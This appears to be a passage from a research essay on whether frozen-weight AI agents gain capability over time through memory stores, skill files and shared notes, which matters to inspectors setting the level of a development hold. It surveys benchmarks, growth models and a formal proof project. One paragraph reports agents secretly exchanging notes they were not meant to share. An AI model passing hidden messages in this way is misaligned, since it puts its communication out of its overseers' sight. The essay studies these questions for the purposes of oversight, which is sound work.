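Clark and Chalmers don't count every tool as part of the mind. Otto consults his notebook whenever it is relevant, can get at the information easily and trusts it automatically. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this is necessary. A calculator that someone occasionally borrows falls outside the basic package of abilities the person carries around, but one that is always at hand could be part of it. Clark's later essay *Memento's Revenge* excludes a book in a home library. It also excludes Google searches on a phone, because people don't automatically trust what they find.

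By these standards, a small memory folder that an agent must check before every task is a lot like Otto's notebook, while a store of 40,000 notes with an unreliable search function is more like the library. Other copies of the model wrote most of those notes, so an agent reading one has usually not endorsed it before, although the agent may well trust the note.

A common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about where the museum is only after he looks. Clark replies that one could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. In both cases the extra step complicates the explanation without improving it.

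Adams and Aizawa object more seriously, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, that Clark infers that a tool is part of the thinking from the fact that it is connected to the thinker. Nerves connect to the muscles they control, but they aren't part of the muscles. Showing that a notebook is part of a mind would require an account of what makes a process cognitive, and Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no well-established one. They propose that cognition must involve representations whose meaning doesn't derive from convention. The writing in a notebook lacks such meaning because it depends on people's agreement about how to read it.

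Clark answers that people can reason by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets, and that those circles also get their meaning from convention. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention determines what circles on paper mean, but it doesn't follow that it also gives a mental image its content. Clark also imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later. He says those pictures would surely be part of the Martians' memory.

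An inspector doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the two sides hardly disagree about what Otto can do. He gets to the museum with the notebook and probably doesn't without it. Adams and Aizawa deny that the notebook is part of his mind, but not that it is useful. A teacher checking whether a pupil understands long division has good reason to take away the calculator, but someone checking whether an engineer can build a bridge has no such reason. Assessing the danger from an AI system is more like checking the engineer, because the danger depends on what the system can do with its tools and memory.

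The objection is partly right about portability, because a thief who wanted the day-180 system would have to copy the store as well as the weights. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that securing harnesses may matter as much as securing models, and the same reasoning applies to a good memory store.

### The argument that memory is only elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show ability that it already has. A defender of accumulated memory might say that it never does more than this, and argue as follows:

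1. The weights determine how likely the model is to produce each output, given the text in its context window.
2. Accumulated state can affect the model only by changing that text.
3. The model wrote the accumulated state itself.
4. Anything the model wrote during earlier tasks, it could also have written during the present one.
5. Therefore the system can do nothing on day 180 that the model could not already do on day 0.

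The claim about the weights is correct for a frozen model. The claim that everything passes through the context window is nearly correct, although saved code also does work outside the model when it runs. The whole argument holds for some notes. For example, if the advice "write out your reasoning" raises a score, the model probably already had the ability.

However, the information in the store often comes from outside the model. Even if the model wrote every note, the notes record error messages, corrections from people and the results of experiments. For example, the model could not have worked out on day 0 that the editing package would change its layer numbering on day 45. Similarly, if the next agent is limited to ten hours of computing, it cannot reproduce a measurement that takes 3,000 hours.

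The claim that the model "could have written" the notes during the present task also depends on an unstated computing budget. With unlimited attempts, a program that types random letters could write any proof. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, offers a more useful standard, which sorts tasks by a model's probability of success under a computing budget. Success is practically impossible below a tiny threshold and reliable above a higher one, so an occasional lucky guess doesn't count as a stable ability.

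Suppose a research task depends on a method that one copy of an agent, working alone, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding in any given hour. If the task allows ten hours, that copy has a 1 − 0.999^10 chance of finding the method, or about 1%. If 1,000 copies each search for ten hours, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999^10,000, which is above 99.99%. If a test can recognize the right method, the copy that found it saves it as a skill file, and almost any copy can then do the task within ten hours. The success rate rises from about 1% to nearly 100% with the same weights and the same time per task.

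Donoway and colleagues offer another way to distinguish drawing out an ability from teaching one, though they developed it for fine-tuning. A model predicts the answer to each training example before it learns from that example, and they count the bits of information needed to correct its predictions. They then subtract the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. The remainder is the useful information that the model has absorbed:

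absorbed information = the sum, over all examples, of (bits needed before learning from that example − bits the finished model needs per new example).

Suppose a model needs 2 bits per answer at the start of training and 0.5 at the end. If it improves abruptly after five examples, it has absorbed 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 bits, which suggests that the ability was latent. If it improves evenly over 1,000 examples, it has absorbed about 750 bits, and the training probably taught it something. An inspector could make a similar comparison with an agent's notes by checking how little text produces the gain. Short notes don't prove that the ability was latent, though, because they can hold information that no model could have guessed, such as a random 40-digit password, which contains only about 133 bits.

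The defender can reply that the laboratory had 1,000 copies and 180 days from the start, so on day 0 it could already do anything that this much work would discover. That is fair, and whoever sets the level of a hold should therefore allow for all the work the system can do while the hold lasts. But the defender has saved the argument by raising the budget from ten hours to 180,000 days, and the reply still doesn't cover information that arrives from outside during the hold. Also, anyone who needs the result by tomorrow can now get it from a single copy with the right skill file, which was almost impossible on day 0.

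## What experiments have measured

Most experiments on frozen models with memory compare an agent that keeps its notes with the same agent starting with an empty memory. The gains from memory are largest when old tasks come back. On new tasks, the gains depend on how much those tasks have in common with the old ones, and several careful tests showed no gain.

### When the same tasks come back

*Learning on the Job* gave agents 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. Another model plays a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent succeeds only if it leaves the bank's database in exactly the right state. The agent has to search about 700 policy documents to find out what the bank allows. Leading models succeed in about 25% of single attempts, and in only about 40% even when the relevant documents are already in the prompt.

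The control agent could search all the documents but remembered nothing between conversations. A second agent was told after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and then wrote a lesson. A third agent did the same, but was also given the verified sequence of actions after each failure. Every agent attempted all 97 tasks once per round, for four rounds. The paper tested Mistral Large in all three conditions and Claude Sonnet 5 in two.

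| Model and feedback | Average success | Solved in round 1 | Solved in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 6 of 97 | 7 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 5 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 9 of 97 | 23 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 22 of 97 | 24 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 26 of 97 | 48 of 97 |

For Mistral Large, verdicts raised average success to 1.6 times the control's level, and corrections to 2.6 times. These averages understate the memory's eventual effect because they include the first round, when the store was still filling up. By the fourth round, Sonnet with corrections solved twice as many tasks as Sonnet without memory.

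Verdicts and corrections helped in different ways. An agent told only that it failed can't record the right answer, so it records what to avoid. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 5 with verdicts and 22 with corrections. Verdicts mostly helped it repeat its successes. After solving a task in one round, it solved it again in the next round 88% of the time with verdicts, compared with 61% without memory.

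The gain from corrections looks mostly like the effect of stored answers. A correction contains the solution, and the harness saves a rule only if it includes all of the solution's decisive details. The agent then always gets the same task again. According to the paper, the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time, so the agent has to recognize the situation before a rule can help. This is a fair objection to the idea that the agent just copies, but the rule still contains the answer to that task.

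The first round gives better evidence about new tasks. By the last tasks in that round, an agent's memory already held lessons from most of the others, yet agents with memory did about as well in that round as agents without it. Lessons from one banking task apparently helped little with the next. The paper suggests that each task depends on its own decisive rule, and it doesn't claim to have measured performance on unfamiliar types of task.

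Memory built by one model also helped the other. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with the store Sonnet had built from corrections, more than with its own. Sonnet rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's store, even though Mistral is a much weaker model. These were again the same 97 tasks, so the result shows that lessons can transfer between models, but not that they help on other tasks.

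All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. They ran each condition once, but the system improved two quite different models, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The feedback in their tests was always correct, whereas real customers would sometimes give wrong feedback. They have released their data and code.

A harder test changes the details each time a task returns, so a saved answer is useless. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) did this with puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. An agent worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule came up eight times, with gaps between appearances and a new grid every time. The agent lost one point for each worked example it requested and one for each wrong answer, and 16 points if it never solved the puzzle.

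After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues froze the agent's memory and gave it 100 new grids for the same 25 rules. They measured the share of the cost that memory saved:

share saved = (cost with memory wiped − cost with memory) / cost with memory wiped.

An agent that remembered every rule perfectly would score 100%. Keeping the worked examples that the model had already paid for, without trying to learn from them, saved 37% for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and 44% for the larger GLM-5.3 Flash.

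The agents' own memories did worse. In an ordinary agent harness, Qwen saved nothing measurable and GLM saved 25%. GPT-6 Luna saved nothing measurable in any of three harnesses. This happened even though the instructions said that the tasks would return with new inputs and that agents would lose a point for each example and each mistake.

Lenton and colleagues then told the agents to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, store it and reuse it. GLM's saving rose to 74%, and GPT-6 Luna's was between 62% and 72%, depending on the harness. Telling the agents to store things liberally, without specifying what, had worked much less well. With that instruction, GPT-6 Luna had saved 42% in one harness and nothing measurable in the other two.

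The records show where the unguided agents went wrong. GLM had written down every rule in words, but its harness displayed only six entries at a time and chose them before the next puzzle was known, so it showed the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. In one of GPT-6 Luna's harnesses, an entry survived the session only if the agent marked it as global, which it never did. Another harness loaded its skill files every time, but they contained general advice that made no difference. Some of these systems accumulated many files but gained almost no capability.

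Qwen had no measurable savings even with the instructions. It saved 34% only when GLM wrote the notes for it and both models had the instructions. So a frozen model can be too weak to write useful notes, or to use good ones without instructions.

### New tasks in a familiar setting

In a real laboratory, an agent would probably repeat exactly the same job less often than it would get a new job with the same software, data and colleagues. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such new jobs in six fields, from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have cryptic names, and it scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

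The benchmark's main measure is the share of the possible improvement that memory achieves:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (highest possible score − score without memory).

The simplest system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window, gained the most, at 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. A system called ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run, at $62.80 for the full benchmark.

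These gains come mainly from local facts, because Asawa and colleagues designed the tasks around details that no model could know from training. The comparison also suggests that agents lose useful information when they summarize. However, 180 days of work by 1,000 agents would not fit in a context window, so a laboratory would have to rely on the methods that did worse in this comparison.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained much larger gains in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*. Their system, StepLearn, can write a tentative rule during a task and use it on the next step. It keeps the rule for later tasks only if the rule's predictions come true in other attempts. By default, they must come true in at least two other attempts and in about two thirds of those with a clear result. The researchers tested StepLearn on 155 website tasks and 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation,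 running each task five times.

With GPT-5-mini as the model, StepLearn raised average success from 46.5% to 59.9% on the websites and from 21.6% to 84.0% in the household simulation. An older memory method, EvoTest, reached 55.6% and 71.3%. StepLearn cost about a third more than the agent without memory on the websites and about a tenth more in the household simulation.

Repetition explains hardly any of the household result. StepLearn already succeeded 85.1% of the time in the first round, when every task was new, and it stayed between 81.3% and 85.8% in all five rounds. In the banking experiment, by contrast, the first round showed no benefit. The likely reason for the difference is that the 134 household tasks belong to six types, such as cleaning an object or heating one, so a lesson about one heating task probably applies to all of them. A rule about one bank customer's credit card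 may not apply to any other customer.

Accumulated lessons may not account for all of the rise. StepLearn's harness also keeps summaries of the current attempt, and on the websites it shows the model records of earlier successes. Without memory, GPT-5-mini scored only 21.6% on household tasks where an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 66.4%. This suggests that something other than the difficulty of the tasks held GPT-5-mini back, perhaps the conventions of the simulation. If so, much of its improvement was elicitation of abilities it already had. The open model's smaller rise, from 66.4% to 88.1%, may better indicate how much memory helps a model that can already handle the setting.

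### How much is extra computing

Xu and colleagues gave every method the same computing budget to separate the effect of memory from that of extra computing. Their system, EvoLib, builds its library by going through a set of problems repeatedly without seeing the correct answers. On programming tasks, for example, it judges its work with tests it writes itself.

The table compares EvoLib with a single attempt and with the best method that works on each problem separately using the same budget. In two cases that method is best-of-N, in which the model writes many answers and picks the one it rates highest. In the third case, the model repeatedly combines its own answers into better ones.

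| Benchmark | Single attempt | Same budget, no shared library | EvoLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 57.0% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| Hard programming tasks | 29.7% | 37.2% | 40.8% |
| Competitive programming | 58.8% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

EvoLib scored between 11 and 20 points higher than a single attempt. Extra computing alone accounts for most of that gain, and the library added between 0 and about 4 points. The library's advantage in programming was larger when the computing budget was smaller, which fits the idea that accumulated state matters most when computing is limited. On the hard programming tasks, one library shared across all problems did better than a separate library for each, so the system was learning something that carried over between problems.

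Xu and colleagues also tested EvoLib on two sets of interactive tasks, in which the agent saw each task only once. Success rose from 53.3% to 57.4% on simulated science experiments and from 62.8% to 72.8% on planning puzzles. Because no task was repeated, these gains can't come from stored answers. The larger gain on planning may be partly because the model could judge its own success there almost perfectly. EvoLib still produced gains on programming with much noisier self-assessment, but Xu and colleagues expect the method to work best where checking a solution is easier than finding one.

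Memory can also make an agent worse. ExpRAG, one of the rival methods, retrieves records of similar past attempts. It scored below the single attempt on four of the five benchmarks, and on the planning puzzles it cut success from 62.8% to 39.4%. This does not necessarily contradict the finding of Asawa and colleagues that a full history beats tidy notes, because their agents kept the complete history of one consistent environment, while ExpRAG retrieves old attempts that look similar but may have failed or needed a different solution.

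### New questions and new puzzles

*Memento-Skills* comes closer to testing general procedures, because it tests the agent on different questions from the ones it practises on. The system used Gemini-3.1-Flash and repaired its skill folders after failures. The paper compared it with a version that could retrieve skills and receive feedback but could not create or rewrite skills.

On 65 unseen questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, the full system scored 66.0% and the restricted version 52.3%, a difference of about nine questions. According to the paper, the agent never used most of its new skills on these questions, because none of them resembled the ones it had learned them from. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from the skill library.

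The result on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, is harder to dismiss. After practising on 788 questions, the system scored 38.7% on 342 others, while the restricted version scored 17.9%. According to the paper, transfer was better because the exam is divided into eight subjects, and the agent often reused a skill from one biology question on another. This fits the difference between the banking and household tasks, since lessons carry over when a set of tasks has a few recurring types.

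Some of the gain may not come from accumulation. In its first round of practice, the full system already answered 30.8% of the questions correctly, far above the restricted version's test score. The comparison is imperfect because the practice and test questions differ and the system was already learning during that round. But the full system can write a new skill for the question it is answering, and that ability might help even if it deleted every skill afterwards.

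In the most direct test of general learning, Lenton and colleagues followed their 200 puzzles with 100 whose rules the agents had never seen. No agent with frozen weights made a measurable saving on these, including those that had stored a working program for each earlier rule. The best estimate, for GLM with full instructions, was a saving of 7% (uncertainty range −2% to 16%).

An agent could have done better by working out the operations common to the puzzles and saving those. The generators for the practice puzzles build all their rules from the same 160 basic functions, and Lenton and colleagues expected the unseen puzzles to share those functions. When they trained Qwen's weights during the same 200 puzzles, the model did improve on unseen ones, so the experience contained information that was useful for new puzzles.

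The researchers caution that most of their runs used fairly small models on the easiest of their three puzzle sets. A stronger model might notice by itself that the rules share parts. The null result is therefore stronger evidence about current memory systems with small models than about what is possible in principle with frozen weights.

### Skills written by people and by models

Another way to measure how much a frozen model could gain is to give it excellent skill files from the start. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 professional tasks in eight fields, along with skill files that people wrote or selected. The files had to explain how to handle a class of problems without revealing the answer to any particular task.

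Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these skills raised average success from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In a typical example, agents had to find flood risks in river data. Without help, they improvised their own statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill file that named the standard distribution American hydrologists use and the functions that calculate it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. The models could evidently already do the calculation but didn't choose the right one without the file.

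The average probably overstates how much skills help with ordinary work, because Li and colleagues chose good skill files and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Among the tasks they kept, those with one to three skill files gained 18 or 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.

Models did badly when they had to write the skills themselves. Li and colleagues asked one agent to read each task and write skill files for it, and then gave the files to a fresh agent. Success fell below the level without any skills:

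| Model | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Skills from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

This result is weaker evidence against accumulated state than it seems, because the agents wrote the files before anyone had attempted the task. They had been told not to solve it, so they had no failures to learn from and no results to check their advice against. In 10 of 12 runs with GPT-5.5 and Gemini that Li and colleagues examined, the second agent never opened the files. In other cases, it followed confident advice that was wrong. In the clearest success, the file worked because it was effectively an answer key for that one task.

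An earlier version of the benchmark gave a milder result. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that on that version human-curated skills raised scores by 16.2 points and self-written ones lowered them by 1.3. The two versions are not strictly comparable, because the later one replaced some tasks and changed the instructions, skills or environments of others (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

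*Skill^∞* (2026) describes a method that starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. On SkillsBench, the success rate was 60.7% with the resulting skills, compared with 56.4% with human-curated skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills that the model wrote without this process. This suggests that self-written skills do poorly because they haven't been tested and revised, rather than because models are generally unable to write useful procedures.

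Together with the puzzle experiment, this changes how to interpret the null results. Frozen models can use good procedures and programs, and can sometimes write them. But they often lack the judgement to save the right thing and a harness that retrieves it at the right moment. A person can supply both with a page of instructions, as Lenton and colleagues did, and a laboratory could do the same on the first day of a hold. Its agents might then accumulate much more than an inspector would expect from an ordinary harness.

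### Evidence from automated alignment research

The work a hold is supposed to protect looks rather different from banking or puzzles. The experiment closest to that work is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The small models' weights changed, but the agents' did not.

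Before each run, four agents wrote a survey of the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting a fresh session for every new idea. Each carried its findings between sessions in a memory file that recorded what it had tried and how well each attempt had worked. They also posted their results and code to a shared forum, and a leaderboard ranked every method, so one agent could extend another's program.

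The agents' methods reduced all ten failures. Human researchers, 28 in total, had proposed ideas for seven of them, and on those seven the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The humans had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time while the agents worked on sycophancy. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the best method closed. This share fell from 23.3% to 17.1% without the forum and from 29.4% to 20.7% without the survey. Removing internet access made no detectable difference.

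Among the studies here, these figures are the only measured effect of shared findings in alignment research. They are an encouraging sign that agents can build on each other's work, but they are very uncertain. Chen and colleagues ran each version once and call the result suggestive. The two scores for the intact system, 23.3% and 29.4%, differ by about as much as the forum's apparent effect. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the memory file that each agent carried between its own sessions.

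The forum probably helped by saving agents from repeating failed ideas and by giving them working code to improve. Both benefits are specific to the problem the agents are working on. Each of these runs dealt with one failure, so the experiment does not show whether agents that have spent two days on sycophancy then do better research on deception. That question matters more for a long hold, because a research programme would keep its library as it moved from one problem to the next.

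Success was also easy to measure here, because the agents had benchmarks to optimize and got a score for each method. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A shared forum could still help such research, but it might just as easily spread persuasive mistakes.

### Short runs and related tasks

The longest run in any of these studies lasted a week. In an extension of their main experiment, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work on each of two larger models for that week. That is at most 84 days of agent work per model. The invented laboratory would do over 2,000 times as much in its 180 days. In most of the other studies, the agents' experience amounts to hundreds of tasks.

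| Study | Experience the agent could build on | Least familiar tasks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning on the Job* | 388 conversations | Other customers of the same bank |
| Lenton and colleagues | 200 puzzles | Puzzles with new rules |
| Asawa and colleagues, database test | 40 questions | Other questions about the same database |
| Zhao and colleagues, website test | 775 attempts | Other tasks on the same websites |
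| *Memento-Skills* | 788 exam questions, in four rounds | Other questions from the same exam |

Even the least familiar tasks in the table closely resemble those the agent learned from. Asawa and colleagues designed their tasks to be similar because a benchmark for learning must contain something the agent can learn. None of the studies tests an agent in one field after it has filled its store in another, for example in biology after practising on software. Such a test would show whether accumulated state can produce abilities that nobody was looking for.

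Another gap in the evidence is that many of these experiments used small or inexpensive models, partly because running hundreds of tasks several times is expensive. A weak model has more to gain from instructions, but it is also worse at working out what to write down. In the banking experiment, corrections added 10.6 percentage points for Mistral Large and 14.9 for the much stronger Sonnet, so that experiment, at least, shows no sign that better models benefit less from memory.

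## Whether gains compound over months or level off

The memory experiments described so far lasted a week at most, while a hold could last for years, so a steady gain in the first week doesn't show whether gains would later compound or level off. Stored material might help agents produce more and better stored material, which would make the gains compound. Or it might save them avoidable work, in which case the gains would level off once only the work that depends on the model was left.

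### Two growth models

Let S(t) be one copy's speed on day t, meaning the useful research it completes in a day divided by what it completed on day 0. (A success rate would be a poor measure here. It can't exceed 100%, so it levels off even in a system that keeps getting better.)

If gains compound, speed grows in proportion to itself:

dS/dt = gS, so S(t) = e^(gt).

If they level off, speed approaches a ceiling C, and the gains shrink as it gets closer:

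dS/dt = k(C − S), so S(t) = C − (C − 1)e^(−kt).

The ceiling on the speedup, C, comes from work that notes and tools can't eliminate. Suppose an agent spends half its day on setup and debugging, which good notes could eliminate, and the other half on thinking of hypotheses and interpreting results, which depend on the model. Even perfect notes would only double its speed, so C = 2. In general, C = 1/(1 − p), where p is the avoidable share of the work. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a faster part can speed up a whole computer. The ceiling may be high, since C = 10 if 90% of the work is avoidable.

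The table shows the results of both formulas for the invented laboratory. Speed rises by 1% a day at first in both cases (g = k = 0.01), and the ceiling is 2. All the numbers are invented.

| Day | Speed if gains compound | Speed if gains level off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 14 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| 30 | 1.35 | 1.26 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 1.59 |
| 180 | 6.05 | 1.83 |

After two weeks, the speed of a system whose gains compound differs by less than 2% from that of a system whose gains level off. An inspector who can measure speed only to within 10% could not tell the two apart for about the first five weeks. By day 180, the system whose gains compound is more than three times as fast as the other. Over the whole period, each copy does the equivalent of 505 days of work at its original speed if gains compound, and 277 days if they level off.

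Real systems need not follow either curve throughout. Growth can compound for a while and then reach a limit, so anyone extrapolating from the early period alone would badly overestimate later growth.

### What could make gains compound

In the invented laboratory, one agent's conversion script became part of another agent's library for running experiments in bulk. A third agent could build a program on that library to choose which experiments to run. Each layer makes the next one quicker to build, but the gains compound only if the agents use some of the time they save to make more tools, and if those tools suit the work that comes next. A tool that speeds up experiments but not toolmaking gives a one-off gain.

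Later work can also build on earlier results, provided they are reliable. If a new result depends on 20 stored findings, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. At 99.9% each, it is 98%. Good checking therefore matters much more to a programme that builds on its own results than to one that answers separate questions.

The advantage that a laboratory with 1,000 copies of a model has over a single researcher is that the copies can pool what they learn. If every copy runs into the same problem and spends half a day solving it alone, the work takes 500 days in total. A good note from the first copy would save almost all of that time. But the note can save it only once, so pooling compounds only if the copies use the saved time to find more things worth sharing. Copies of one model may also tend to have the same ideas, which would leave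 them with less to share than one would expect from 1,000 copies.

Agents may pool their findings even when nobody wants them to. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had shared findings through notes they were not meant to exchange. Some of this happened during training, so it isn't a clean example of accumulation with frozen weights.

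### The formal proofs of 2026

The best evidence that agents can build on their own results at a large scale is probably a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every logical step. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

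The first attempts failed. The agents lost track of the state of the project, and DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they duplicated one another's work. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab at Columbia University that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements. Agents use the graph to decide what to prove next, and they search ordinary-language descriptions of the theorems for results to reuse. Excluding boilerplate, only about 7% of the final proof's lines came from the failed attempts. The agents seem to have succeeded because their accumulated state was well organized, although this was not a controlled comparison.

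Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by day 2, more than 10,000 by day 6 and about 30,300 by the end. Their daily rate rose from roughly 1,000 to 2,000 and then 4,000. Some of this acceleration may come from compounding, but the agents may also have spent more of the early days on planning, and the count depends on how finely they divided the argument.

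One clear case of reuse came on day 10, when an agent finished a step in 2 hours and 16 minutes that another agent had expected to take weeks. It was that fast mostly because the agent had already written a proof that contained the hard part. The time saved is hard to measure because the agents' estimates were unreliable. For example, on the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of another major theorem, and they finished it that evening.

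About 97% of the theorems ended up in the final proof, but that doesn't mean they were reused many times. Agents proved many of them because a particular later step needed them, and a theorem that supports only one step saves no work after that.

Much of what the agents reused came from people. The agents followed a published exposition of the argument, built on Mathlib (a large community library of checked mathematics) and adapted 106 files from two human projects. Kevin Buzzard, who leads one of those projects, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the mathematics from the work, but a lot about what automatic formalization can now do.

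Anthropic researchers tried the method in a second, much smaller project, using three personal Claude subscriptions. In three days, agents that collaborated entirely through Prove2Me formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem, the result that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

These projects had almost ideal conditions for accumulation. The agents knew that the theorem was true and roughly how the proof went. Lean rejected wrong proofs, and a proved theorem never goes out of date. But Lean can't check whether an unproved statement is true, so agents had to review each other's statements. On the last day of the Fermat project, one reviewer passed a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anybody had tried to prove it. Open-ended alignment research has nothing as reliable as Lean, and agents doing it would often not know whether they were getting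 closer to an answer.

The projects also don't show that a finished library makes the next project faster. The Fermat proof isn't yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib, and Buzzard found that it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a 96-core machine. Agents could clean it up, but that would be extra work, and such work grows with the library.

### Why gains may level off

Outdated facts can make a memory worse than none at all. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks in which the right way to use a tool changes without warning. After a complete reversal, a system whose memory only ever added entries succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for a system with no memory. Their own system, which withdraws an entry once enough new evidence contradicts it, succeeded 95% of the time. To isolate the effect of memory, they used fixed programs instead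 of a language model to make the decisions. The results show how outdated entries do harm, but not how much they would harm a capable agent that might notice something wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also work out when this happens. Let ξ be the chance that the memory brings up an outdated entry, η the chance that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit from entries that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good if

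ξ × η > b.

For example, if an outdated entry comes up in 40% of tasks and the agent relies on it half the time, the loss is 20 percentage points. The memory is worth having only if the correct entries add more than that. A laboratory can withdraw old entries so that outdated ones come up less often, and make agents check entries so that they rely on outdated ones less often.

*The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that researchers focus more on accumulating and retrieving material than on governing or discarding it. An agent may therefore have to develop some of its own methods for governing and discarding material.

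Summaries lose information too. *Learning on the Job* describes work by Zahn and Chana, who found that compressing an agent's memory removed 60% of its facts and could silently remove constraints on the agent's behaviour. If every round of compression kept a random 40% of the facts, about 6% would survive three rounds. A good summary keeps the important facts, so the loss of useful information should be smaller.

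Similar entries can interfere with each other as a store grows. *Learning on the Job* cites AgingBench, a benchmark that lists this interference as a separate cause of decline in deployed agents, alongside failure to update everything that depends on a revised entry. In the laboratory, an agent searching for "layer numbering" might find twelve notes about different versions of two packages and pick the wrong one.

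Agents that write to the same file can also destroy each other's work. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which several agents updated a shared table of contract terms at the same time and kept only 41 of the 57 required facts. A rebuilt version with a separate page for each contract had all 57. This kind of loss seems fairly easy to prevent once someone has noticed it.

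An agent may also add to a library without using it. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems meant to build reusable mathematical tools. Both had reportedly improved scores, but agents hardly ever reused the functions they had saved. The gains seemed to come mainly from letting the model correct itself and comparing several answers. In a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, the same researchers found that its advantage vanished once the model without a library was given the same computing budget.

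These systems used much weaker models than those of late 2026, but the contrast with the Fermat project may be due as much to how the agents chose what to store as to model strength. LEGO-Prover saved lemmas that might be useful later, while the Fermat agents worked backwards from a target theorem. In open-ended research, it is often unclear what agents will need in three months, so they will probably save much of their library speculatively, as LEGO-Prover did.

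### Sessions that never reset

An agent can also carry its experience forward by staying in one long session. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave three models ordinary benchmark tasks in sequence, with up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or 40 software issues per session, and compared the results with the same tasks in fresh sessions. The tasks in a sequence shared a codebase or a simulated phone, so the models could learn from earlier ones, though the tasks were not designed to reward this.

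The models' accuracy improved little or not at all. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 2 percentage points of their usual scores on average, while DeepSeek v4 Pro dropped 5.9 points. But the models wrote 20% to 60% less. On the software issues, for example, they opened fewer files and started editing sooner. Total costs may not fall as much, because the model has to read a longer history each time. In terms of the growth models, this is a gain in speed but not in capability.

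Reliability also fell. Froger and colleagues measured the share of tasks that a model solved in every repeated run, and this share dropped in 8 of 9 combinations of model and test. On the software issues, GPT-5.4's average success rate hardly changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs dropped by 7.6 percentage points.

The agents' own tools partly explain how this can happen. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped after 130. Later tasks reused the script and its hidden assumption that there were no more contacts. Across the three models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The runs may also have differed in other ways, so the limit may not account for the whole gap.

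When Froger and colleagues raised the context window on the software tests from 200,000 tokens to a million, so that the agents could keep far more of their history, every model did worse, and DeepSeek ended up 15.1 points below its score in fresh sessions. On the assistant tasks, a much smaller window forced the system to summarize constantly, and some models spent extra effort working out again what the summaries had left out. No window size seems to avoid both problems.

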